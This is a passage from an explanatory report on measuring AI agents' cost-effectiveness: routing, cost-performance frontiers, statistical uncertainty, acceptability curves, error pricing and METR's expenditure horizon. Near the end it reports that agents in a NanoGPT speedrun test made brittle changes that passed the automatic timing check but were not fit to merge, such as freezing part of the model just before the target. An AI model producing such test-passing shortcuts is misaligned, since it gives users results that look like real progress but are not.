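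CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the two costs cover the same work but leave out the money spent on failures. Suppose two models each solve the same 50 tasks out of 100. Model X spends $1 on every task, while model Y spends 80 cents on each task it solves and $5 on each one it fails. Under CAISI's method, Y would be 20% cheaper, although the full bill is $100 for X and $290 for Y. The 53% and 41% therefore compare only the cost of solved tasks, and the difference in a buyer's total bill could be quite different.

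In September 2025, CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. In May 2026, it still put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind in ability, but found it more cost-efficient than others at its level. The two findings cover different models and comparisons, so they don't measure a trend, but a cost ranking from one year is a poor guide to the next year's.

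CAISI had no cost comparison for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The foundation publishes scores alongside the cost per task. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run o3 at a high setting. Few people would pay that much to solve a puzzle, but the result showed early on what the model could do with a very large budget.

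### Choosing a model for each question

All these comparisons assume that a buyer picks one agent and uses it for everything. Routing, which means choosing a model separately for each task, can do better than the random mixtures discussed earlier because models fail on different questions. In an invented set of 100 questions, model X solves 70, model Y solves 60, and both solve 45. A router that always picked a model that could solve the question, whenever one could, would get 70 + 60 − 45 = 85 right and make half as many errors as X alone.

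Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much perfect routing could achieve. They gave 21 models the questions from 16 benchmarks, mostly on programming, and ran each model ten times on every question. For each question, their imaginary router picks the model with the highest value of

α × quality − (1 − α) × cost,

where both quality and cost are on a scale from 0 to 1. Varying α from 0 to 1 traces out a frontier. This is net benefit in different units, since dividing by 1 − α gives quality times α/(1 − α), minus cost, and α/(1 − α) acts as the willingness to pay.

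When only quality matters, the frontier's top score is

(1/N) Σₙ maxₗ μₙₗ,

where μₙₗ is model l's chance of answering question n correctly and N is the number of questions. In other words, the router always picks the model with the best chance and accepts whatever that model answers.

Nobody knows these chances exactly. If 21 models all have a 50% chance on a question and each makes ten attempts, the luckiest will get about eight right on average, and a naive calculation would put the router's accuracy at 79% instead of 50%. Economists call this the optimiser's curse. Fowler and colleagues found that it inflated accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%. They corrected for it in two ways, by extrapolating from how the estimate falls as the number of attempts grows, and by fitting a statistical model of the questions' difficulty and each model's strengths.

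After the correction, routing reduced the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. The router could also match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. The paper describes the 54% as a comparison at matched cost, but that figure averages benchmark results from a router that optimizes only for quality.

The 54% also sounds larger than the gain in solved questions. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which reduces the average error rate from 17.6% to 11.2%, or by a little over a third. The published figure is higher because it averages the percentage reductions, and easy benchmarks have large ones. These four show the pattern:

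| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect routing | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (Python) | 97.4% | 99.5% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 98.8% | 99.5% | 57% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 14% |

A gain of less than one percentage point on TruthfulQA counts as a 57% reduction in the error rate, while a 13-point gain on BigCodeBench counts as only a 21% reduction. The gain in percentage points is the more useful measure for a buyer who pays for each solved task.

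The paper's other headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, also involves choosing among answers. Several models answer each question, possibly several times, and a judge picks out a correct answer if there is one. Suppose three models have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that picks the best model succeeds 60% of the time. If all three answer and the judge recognises a right answer, the success rate is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 75%. Further attempts raise it more.

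Fowler and colleagues state that this calculation assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing, so the 82% is an upper limit. Programming problems with thorough tests come close to having such a judge, but difficult diagnoses and research reports do not. If a judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts give it more wrong answers to accept. In the simplest version, every model answers every question, so the buyer pays for at least 21 answers to get one.

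The 54% figure doesn't depend on a judge, but it is also an upper limit on what a router could achieve, because it assumes the router always picks the model with the best chance on each question. A real router has to predict which model that is from the question's wording. The paper calls the improvement "achievable today" with straightforward strategies, but a calculation that assumes perfect choices can't establish that.

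On HumanEval, where the example tests were an imperfect check on the answers, an escalation chain of the newer models cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 and was 4.6 points less accurate. That may be a good trade, but it is well short of matching the best model at 85% lower cost. The results for agents could be better or worse. Fowler and colleagues kept one model throughout each agent run and point out that switching models between steps might bring further gains.

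### When cost reverses a ranking

The agent with the highest score is always on the frontier unless a cheaper one ties with it, but it may still be too expensive for a particular buyer. Buyers can judge this from how much more it costs than the next agent down the frontier, a difference that varied enormously in HAL. The table compares these two agents on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Most accurate agent | Next on the frontier | Extra tasks solved | Extra cost | Cost per extra task |
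|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | GPT-5, 69.7% | o4-mini (high), 58.0% | 36 | $20 | $0.56 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5, 42.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29.0% | 40 | $162 | $4.06 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | Claude Opus 4.1, 51.1% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high), 37.8% | 6 | $346 | $58 |
| GAIA (research questions) | Claude Opus 4 (high), 64.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high), 64.2% | 1 | $543 | $543 |

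On USACO, GPT-5 stays in first place for anyone who values a solved problem at more than 56 cents. On CORE-Bench Hard, one more success from Opus 4.1 costs $58. Each task there consists of reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code, so that price is reasonable if the alternative is a day of a researcher's time. On GAIA, few people would pay $543 for one more answer, so the ranking reverses for nearly every buyer.

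Rankings are therefore most likely to reverse when the leading scores are close and the prices are far apart, which is often the case near the top of a leaderboard. Accounting for cost doesn't change the ranking when the better agent is also cheaper, as with GPT-5 with SeeAct compared to Claude with Browser-Use, or when its lead is large relative to the extra cost.

Scores are least reliable for comparing agents with nearly equal accuracy. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered one more GAIA question correctly, it would have tied with Opus 4 at less than a fifth of the cost, and Opus 4 would have dropped off the frontier.

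## Statistical uncertainty in a cost-performance frontier

The scores and costs on a cost-performance frontier are estimates from a limited number of runs. Many agents are on the frontier by margins as small as the one-question lead on GAIA. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated scores and costs for seven benchmarks from HAL's logs and compared each agent on the frontiers with the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, they could not rule out that the two agents were equally accurate.

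### Why the observed points are unreliable

Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of tasks. All four steps along the frontier were significant on USACO, which has 307 tasks, but none of the six were on a customer-service benchmark with 50. Srinivasan and Menzies used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where exactly one agent succeeds and checks whether the wins are split more unevenly than chance would plausibly produce. If there are five such tasks and one agent wins them all, a split that uneven has a 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, probability of occurring by chance. With six out of six, the probability is 3.1%. A lead of fewer than six tasks therefore can't pass the usual 5% test, and six tasks are 12 percentage points on a 50-task benchmark. Correcting for the many pairs of agents requires an even larger lead. On 48 software tasks, a run that cost $170.78 beat one that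 cost $34.16 by 14.6 points, but even that gap did not pass. Failing the test doesn't prove that two agents are equally good.

Results also vary between runs. After one run, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task looks the same as one that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. Only repeated runs can distinguish them. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning machine-learning models, therefore warns that its intervals for agents run only once don't show how much their scores would vary between runs.

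A few very expensive runs can dominate the average cost. *Evaluating health care technologies* (Al, 2001) describes the same pattern in hospitals, where most patients cost little and a few with complications cost a great deal. Statisticians often average the logarithms of such data, which gives the wrong figure for a budget. Two runs that cost $1 and $100 have a geometric mean of $10, which implies a total of $20, but the bill is $101. Leaving out the extreme runs also understates the bill. The *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* excludes the cost of the HumanEval problem that LATS did not finish, although it counts the problem as a failure.

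Finally, the optimiser's curse, which inflated the routing estimates, also affects frontiers. An agent is on the frontier only if it scores higher than every cheaper agent, so the frontier over-represents agents whose measured score was too high, or measured cost too low, by chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for accuracy alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it estimates that luck added 0.9 points to the 79.2% scored by the two entries tied for first out of 173. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

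The bias grows with the number of candidates. *PACE* (2026) simulated a search for a better multi-agent design in which no candidate was better than the baseline. The best of 20 candidates appeared better than it was by 6.9 points on average, compared with 0.3 points for a single candidate. With 20 candidates, a naive test wrongly confirmed an improvement 24.6% of the time, compared with 2% for a nested evaluation, which separates choosing from testing. An evaluator who tries many scaffolds and settings should therefore use new tasks to retest those on the frontier.

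### Two agents on HealthAgentBench

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six agents on 75 medical tasks, such as correcting X-ray reports and finding errors in patient records, giving each agent one scored attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 tasks for $353.89, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 for $136.15. Both agents are on the frontier. Opus solved five more tasks than Sonnet for an extra $217.74, so its ICER is about $44 per extra success.

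The accuracy gap is 6.7 points. If the two sets of results were independent, its standard error would be

√[(0.573 × 0.427 + 0.507 × 0.493) / 75] = 0.081,

or 8.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to +23 points, so Sonnet could be the more accurate agent. If the gap stayed the same, it would take about 430 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

Which models are on the frontier depends just as much on small differences in results. GPT-6 Astra also solved 38 tasks, for about $284, but it is not on the frontier because Sonnet solved as many for less. If it had solved one more task, it would have been on the frontier.

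The cost gap is much more certain than the accuracy gap, but 83% of it comes from 20 of the 75 tasks, ten on MRI scans and ten on choosing pathology slides. Each agent had seven successes on those 20 tasks. On the other 55, Opus solved five more than Sonnet for about $36 extra, or about $7 per additional success. The overall figure of $44 per additional success would therefore mislead a hospital that doesn't need help with MRI scans or slides. The $7 figure also calls for caution, because the tasks were divided up after the results were known.

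### When the denominator may be zero

The ICER divides the cost gap by the accuracy gap, so when the accuracy gap is small, a small change in the results can move the ICER from a large positive number to a large negative one. If Opus had solved one task fewer, the ratio would be $54, and with three fewer it would be $109. With five fewer, the accuracy gap would be zero and the ratio undefined. With six fewer, the ratio would be −$218, because Opus would be worse and more expensive. *Costs, effects and C/E-ratios alongside a clinical trial* (van Hout, Al and colleagues, 1994) points out that the ratio of two normally distributed quantities has no finite mean or variance, so the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply.

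Health economists can use Fieller's method instead. It finds every ratio R for which R × ΔE − ΔC is not significantly different from zero, where ΔE is the difference in effect and ΔC the difference in cost. If the cost gap is treated as fixed, the interval for the two Claude agents starts at about $13 per extra success and has no upper limit, because the accuracy gap might be zero or negative.

Confidence limits on a cost-effectiveness ratio can be confusing. O'Brien and Briggs (2002), in *Analysis of uncertainty in health care cost-effectiveness studies*, compared an implanted defibrillator with a drug in 430 patients. The implant cost C$49,115 more and added 0.23 years of life, or about C$214,000 per year gained, but the 95% interval for the extra survival ran from −0.12 to 0.57 years. Fieller's method gave limits for the ratio of C$86,800 and −C$408,000. The negative limit represents the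 possibility that the implant costs more and shortens life, not that it saves money.

Net benefit avoids the division. For a willingness to pay of w, the difference in net benefit between two agents is w × ΔE − ΔC, and its variance is

w² var(ΔE) + var(ΔC) − 2w cov(ΔE, ΔC).

This stays finite when ΔE is zero. At $100 per success, Opus's advantage over Sonnet is $3.76 per task, with a 95% interval from about −$12 to $20 if the cost gap is treated as fixed. The interval is now easy to read, but it includes zero, so the buyer still doesn't know which agent is better.

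### Acceptability curves

Van Hout and colleagues proposed the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which shows how likely an option is to be the better buy at each willingness to pay. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019) describes it as a standard part of health economic evaluation that NICE's methods guide includes. The original version used a fitted normal distribution, but resampling is simpler. For a benchmark of 75 tasks, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

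1. Draw 75 tasks at random from the 75, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate each agent's accuracy and average cost on the drawn tasks.
3. Work out each agent's net benefit at every willingness to pay, and record which agent has the highest.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, then plot each agent's share of wins against willingness to pay.

Each resample must use the same tasks for every agent. If the evaluator drew tasks separately for each agent, one might get mostly easy tasks and another mostly hard ones, which would add variation that isn't in the real comparison, where all agents face the same tasks. The evaluator must also keep each run's cost together with its result, since failed runs often cost more. If there are several runs per task, the evaluator can resample the runs too.

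Pairing could greatly reduce the standard error of the accuracy gap on HealthAgentBench. Given the number of successes in each category, the two Claude agents could disagree on as few as seven tasks, with Opus solving six and Sonnet one. The standard error would then be 3.4 percentage points instead of 8.1. The table approximates Opus's acceptability curve for both standard errors, with the cost gap fixed and the accuracy gap normally distributed.

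| Value of a success | Opus's average advantage per task | Chance that Opus is the better buy, if results are independent | Same, with the fewest possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$1.57 | 17% | 1% |
| $50 | $0.43 | 54% | 60% |
| $100 | $3.76 | 68% | 86% |
| $200 | $10.43 | 74% | 94% |
| $1,000 | $63.76 | 78% | 97% |

The curve crosses 50% at the ICER of $44. At very high values, cost hardly matters, so the curve levels off at the probability that Opus is truly more accurate, which is 79% in the independent case.

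In the 1994 paper's example, 25 patients with sepsis received a high dose of the drug anakinra and 25 received a placebo. With benefit measured in lives saved, the drug's curve reached 95% at about 42,000 guilders per life, excluding the drug's price. The curve levelled off at about 82% when benefit was measured in patients discharged alive, so the drug would not have been 95% certain to be worthwhile at any willingness to pay.

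*Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs, 2004) explains that, strictly speaking, these percentages are probabilities only in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated prior belief. It also explains that such a curve need not rise from 0 to 100%, contrary to a common assumption. The curve starts above zero if the option might be cheaper, and it can fall as willingness to pay rises if the option might be cheaper but worse.

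### The likeliest winner may not be the best choice

An acceptability curve counts how often an agent wins, but not by how much. Suppose X and Z are specialists in different kinds of task and Y is an all-rounder. At one willingness to pay, the resamples (simplified here to two kinds) give these net benefits per task:

| Share of resamples | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $12 | $10 | $4 |
| 45% | $4 | $10 | $12 |
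| **Average** | **$8.40** | **$10** | **$7.60** |

X has the highest chance of being best, at 55%, and Y is never best. But Y has the highest average, so a buyer with many tasks should choose Y. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed a remedy for comparisons of several options, now called the cost-effectiveness acceptability frontier. At each willingness to pay, it shows only the option with the highest expected net benefit, together with the probability that this option is really the best. It would show Y with a probability of zero, which warns the buyer that Y is a compromise. (This frontier plots probability against willingness to pay, so it is a different graph from the cost-performance frontier.)

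The curve also doesn't show how large the differences in cost and accuracy are. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) shows that very different combinations of cost and effect can produce the same curve. For example, multiplying every difference in cost and accuracy by ten would leave the curve unchanged, because the same agent would have the higher net benefit in each resample. An evaluator should therefore publish the average net benefits alongside the curve.

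A buyer who has to decide now should choose the agent with the highest expected net benefit, even if its lead is uncertain. O'Brien and Briggs explain that uncertainty matters when deciding whether to pay for more evidence. At $100 per success, the buyer should choose Opus, although in the independent case there is a 32% chance that Sonnet would have been better. The expected loss from that risk is about $1.70 per task. For a hospital with 10,000 similar tasks, this comes to about $17,000, so the hospital has good reason to test both agents on another 75 tasks for roughly $490. With only 100 tasks, the expected loss is $170, and further testing would cost more than it could save.

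Evaluators can also spend less by not running every agent on every task. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed HAL's software results using successive halving, which tests every agent on a small budget, drops the lower-scoring half and repeats. About 80% of the time, this found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, at 6.6% of the cost of full testing. The saving was smaller when the cost of each task wasn't known in advance.

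### What AI evaluators publish now

Acceptability curves appear in studies of AI as a medical treatment, but they seem to be missing from published comparisons of AI agents. Several papers report related analyses. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies when agents should stop making tool calls, reports a paired bootstrap (the kind of resampling described above) across a range of values for a parameter λ. *PACE* redraws its accuracy-cost frontier for each of 5,000 resamples and publishes a band meant to contain the whole curve with at least 95% confidence. The band shows how far the frontier might move, but not which agent a particular buyer should choose.

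Xu and colleagues calculate how often each model would rank first on resampled tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three models rank first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time. These figures roughly correspond to the far right of an acceptability curve, where a success is worth so much that cost no longer matters. To calculate the rest of the curve, an evaluator would need only the result and cost of each run.

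## Putting a value on success and comparing agents with human labour

A cost-performance frontier shows what each extra success costs, but the buyer still has to decide what a success is worth. To do so, the buyer can put a price on errors, compare an agent's cost per correct result with a person's fee, or compare what agents and people achieve with the same budget.

### Pricing the errors

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score a model on each question with the formula

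r = −(C + λ_L L + λ_E E + λ_A A)

C is the cost in dollars and L is the waiting time. E is 1 if the answer is wrong, A is 1 if the model declines to answer, and each is 0 otherwise. The price of error, λ_E, is the most the buyer would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The other two λs are the prices of a second's wait and of a missing answer. The best model is the one with the highest average r.

If only accuracy and cost matter, the average of r is λ_E × e − c − λ_E, where e is accuracy and c is average cost. This is net benefit at a willingness to pay of λ_E, minus a constant that is the same for every model.

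The formula can favour a less accurate system when that system can decline to answer. Suppose agent X answers every question and gets 80% right, while agent Y gets 75% right, gets 5% wrong and declines the other 20%. If an error costs $100 and a missing answer costs $10, X's failures cost an average of $20 a question and Y's cost $7. Y is the better choice unless it costs at least $13 more per question to run, even though X is more accurate.

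To show how a buyer might find λ_E, Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis. They put the average malpractice payout at $500,000. They also assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. On these figures one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs $333. (They also give a rounder figure of $1,000.)

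This estimate covers only what the doctor's side pays and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. If patients lost an average of a tenth of a QALY per error, NICE's standard range would value the harm from each error at £2,500 to £3,500. The cost of an error, like the cost of running an agent, therefore depends on whose costs the buyer counts.

#### When the strongest model wins

Zellinger and Thomson applied the formula to 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested three reasoning models and three others. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

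If waiting costs nothing, the reasoning models did better on average once an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the detailed results, or 1 cent, according to the abstract. Both thresholds are very low, since five minutes spent redoing work costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Waiting time matters more. When a minute's wait cost $10, the reasoning models were the better choice only if an error cost more than about $100.

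Zellinger and Thomson also tested two-model chains, in which a cheaper model passes the questions it is unsure about to a stronger one. When waiting cost nothing and an error cost more than 10 cents, the strong model alone usually did better than a chain. The exception was the chain that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the strong model alone even when an error cost $10,000. Llama was weak by itself but good at recognising its own mistakes. It also graded the answers, though, and Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this may have made its self-checking look better than it was.

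They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because an error costs much more than a query. Recent prices for short tasks support this. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the two best models scored 82.5% for less than 25 cents a task, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 78% for 3 cents. Each extra success from the stronger models therefore cost less than $5.

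The advice is less reliable for agents, whose runs can cost hundreds of times as much as answering a single question. On GAIA, using the most accurate agent instead of a cheaper one cost $543 for each additional correct answer. A buyer who put the price of an error at $333, below that incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), should have chosen the cheaper agent.

A buyer who is unsure of the price of error can check whether the same model is best across a plausible range of prices, which Zellinger and Thomson say is often the case. A buyer who has to pick one model now and cares only about the average result can use the average of the plausible prices, because r changes in proportion to the price.

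### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, avoid asking the buyer for a price. Their measure resembles Irregular's cost per success, but they calculate it separately for each problem:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of success

If each attempt succeeds with probability R, a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert as a fallback. They define the frontier cost-of-pass as the cost of the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or the expert, averaged over the benchmark.

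The human expert's fee is estimated from typical wages and working times, assuming that the expert is always right. It ranges from 2 cents for adding two-digit numbers to $58 for a graduate-level science question in GPQA Diamond. A problem from AIME, a school mathematics competition, costs $20.

Erol and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, with eight attempts per problem. The table shows the AIME results for five of them. The last two columns give the average cost per problem when the buyer can use either that model or an expert, with the expert paid US wages in the first column and Indian wages in the second.

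| Model | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | With a $20 expert | With a $4.55 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.02 | $2.03 | $0.49 |
| o1 | 72.5% | $0.52 | $2.85 | $1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | $0.04 | $3.41 | $0.84 |
| o1-mini | 53.3% | $0.07 | $4.80 | $1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | $0.01 | $14.01 | $3.20 |

Most of the money in the last two columns goes to the expert. The $2.03 per problem for o3-mini, for example, assumes that an expert solves three of the 30 problems, which adds $2.00 to the average, and that the model solves the rest, which adds about 3 cents. The results therefore depend mainly on the expert's fee and on how many problems a model never solved in eight attempts. With the cheaper expert, o1 falls behind both DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, because its higher running cost outweighs what it saves in expert fees.

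The most cost-effective models were small ones for simple arithmetic and reasoning models for hard mathematics, despite the latter's higher prices. Without any reasoning models, the frontier cost on AIME would have been about five times as high.

The frontier cost also fell quickly as new models came out. Fitting the curve a × e^(−bt) + c gives a halving time of about 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 7.1 months on AIME. These halving times apply only to the part of the cost above the floor c, so the total cost falls more slowly if c is above zero.

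Taking the most common of three or four answers did not lower the cost-of-pass on any of the six benchmarks. A reduction was unlikely because three votes cost three times as much as one, so they would have to more than triple the success rate. That is impossible for a model that already succeeds more than a third of the time. But people use voting when they can't tell which answer is right, whereas the cost-of-pass assumes that they can. When they can, retrying until an answer passes is cheaper than voting.

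### Adding the cost of human checking

Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time. Its cost-of-pass is $2 / 0.5, or $4. If checking each attempt takes $10 of a person's time, the cost-of-pass rises to ($2 + $10) / 0.5, or $24. The buyer pays for two checks per success on average, because failed attempts need checking too. Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking out of their main results but explain how to add it.

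Checking can also change which agent is cheaper. Here the first agent competes with one that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time:

| Checking cost per attempt | $2 agent, 50% success | $6 agent, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| $10 | $24.00 | $20.00 |

The more accurate agent becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $4.67. If a person would do the task for $22, the buyer should use the $6 agent, but the $2 agent would be worse than using no agent.

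This comparison with a person's fee holds even if the buyer allows only one attempt. If each attempt costs c, each check costs h, and the buyer pays a person H after every failure, the average cost is c + h + (1 − R)H, which is less than H exactly when (c + h) / R is less than H. This is the price-of-error method with the person's fee as the price of an error.

The omission matters for claims about how much cheaper AI is than people. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that leading models did GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. That figure covers only computing time and API charges. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the experts in 47.6% of blind comparisons.

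Suppose an expert charges $100 for a task, the model costs $1, and the expert redoes the 52.4% of tasks on which the model did worse. Even if checking is free, the average cost is $1 + 52.4% × $100, or $53.40, so the model saves less than half the expert's fee rather than cutting it a hundredfold. With $25 of checking per task, the cost is $78.40, and at $46.60 of checking the saving disappears. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues also analyse models with human oversight in *GDPval* (2025), and they conclude in slides for a 2026 conference that a model with expert review can take less time and money than an expert working alone. This claim is much weaker than the hundredfold figure but more useful to an employer.

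#### Independent retries

The $4 figure assumes that every attempt has the same 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model with 50% accuracy on a benchmark doesn't have a 50% chance on each question, so it may never answer a given question correctly, however many times it tries.

The objection is correct for anyone who divides average cost by average accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, and each attempt costs $2. Dividing the averages gives $4 per success, but the expected cost per success is $2.22 on the first task and $20 on the second, an average of $11.11. Erol and colleagues avoid most of this problem by estimating the probability of success separately for each question. Their estimates are still rough, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a question has a 66% chance of failing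 all eight attempts and looking as if it could never solve it.

#### Recognisable success

The cost-of-pass also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer and stop there. Erol and colleagues show how this can mislead by having a small model guess at random on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. Its cost-of-pass was about a fiftieth of a cent, while the best real model's was $8.07. If paying an expert to check each answer cost $10, the guesser would cost about $40 per correct answer. A model with o1's average accuracy and price would cost about $14, assuming it had the same chance of being right on every question.

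Checkers also make mistakes, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out how this affects retries. If a is the probability that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and b the probability that it is wrong but the checker accepts it, a buyer needs 1/(a + b) attempts on average to get an accepted answer, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is b/(a + b).

If the $2 agent is paired with a $10 check that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a is 0.475 and b is 0.05. The average cost falls slightly, from $24 to about $23, because the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer and stops early. But about one in ten accepted answers is wrong. If each undetected error costs $100, the average cost including these errors is about $32. With the same checker, nearly half the accepted answers would be wrong on harder tasks where the agent succeeds only 10% of the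 time.

Retrying is therefore most attractive where checks are cheap and strict, including for a malicious user who can see whether an attack has worked. Some software tasks allow such checks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether models could fix real software issues and write computer-checkable proofs that the fixes were correct. When Claude Opus 4.8 had a formal specification, requiring a proof changed its token use by less than 6%. The specification also reduced the input tokens per resolved issue from 517,000 to 389,000. A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so a person may still need to check that the specification describes the right behaviour.

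### The expenditure horizon

Some work has no single point of success. A programmer who is making software faster can always try for another 1%, and the question is how much improvement each budget buys. For work like this, METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as a person with the same money:

expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

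Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach for x dollars, and "sup" means the upper limit of the budgets that meet the condition. On a graph, this limit is the budget at which the person's curve overtakes the agent's.

Agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so at some budget in between they perform equally well. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly, and a second run adds little because few are left. People improve more slowly but continue to find improvements as the budget grows.

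#### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the work behind every record from its code and discussion. METR scaled the model's estimates up to match the interviews and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

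METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments. METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero because their apparent gains disappeared in the re-runs. The best two were Opus 4.8, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%. At METR's rate, the same gains would have cost about $3,750 and $2,500 in human labour. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest was worth about $250,000, so it concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest's progress.

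Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful, because the agents always had the GPUs available and ran many experiments. The human estimate leaves out computing costs, but including them would make little difference. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for a combined 25 records, or about $300 a record.

METR argues that a more efficient scaffold wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. In an invented example, one agent finds a 1% speed-up after spending $500, another finds the same speed-up after spending $2,400, and neither finds anything more. Paying a person to find it would cost $2,500, so both agents have a horizon of $2,500. The horizon doesn't reflect that the first agent saves the buyer $2,000 and the second only $100. METR calls this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the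 horizon easier to explain and estimate.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own figures show:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row and well behind in the other two. The $14,400 figure is also extrapolated from the curve, because it exceeds what METR allowed an agent to spend.

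The true human cost could easily be higher than $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year. It also leaves out the work behind research papers that inspired some of the records. The ranking of the two newest models is more reliable than either dollar figure, but it is still weak evidence because each model was run only once.

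The timings also overstate the value of some of the agents' gains. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes fit to merge into the shared code. The maintainer would have rejected the other changes as brittle. One of them, for example, froze part of the model just before it reached the target. These changes are another example of work that passes an automatic test but that a buyer wouldn't want.

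METR lists several other problems:

- Earlier agents may already have found the easy improvements, which shortens the horizon. At least one record before number 78 was the work of an AI.
- Agents may remember later records from their training data. In trial runs from a much older record, Opus 4.7 openly proposed "known speedrun improvements". None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78.
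- OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on this contest.
- The measure works poorly where progress comes in rare, large jumps, because neither curve is then easy to estimate.

The tested models are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### When agents win at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake the agent at some budget. If the agent achieves more at every budget, the curves never cross, and the horizon can't distinguish an agent that is slightly better than people from one that is far better.

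The measure becomes unreliable before that point. Suppose an agent gains 0.4% almost immediately and then another 1% for every $3,000. If people need $2,500 for each 1%, they catch up at $6,000. If they need $2,800, they catch up at $16,800, and if they need $3,000, they never do. When the two rates are close, small errors in the human estimate cause large changes in the horizon.

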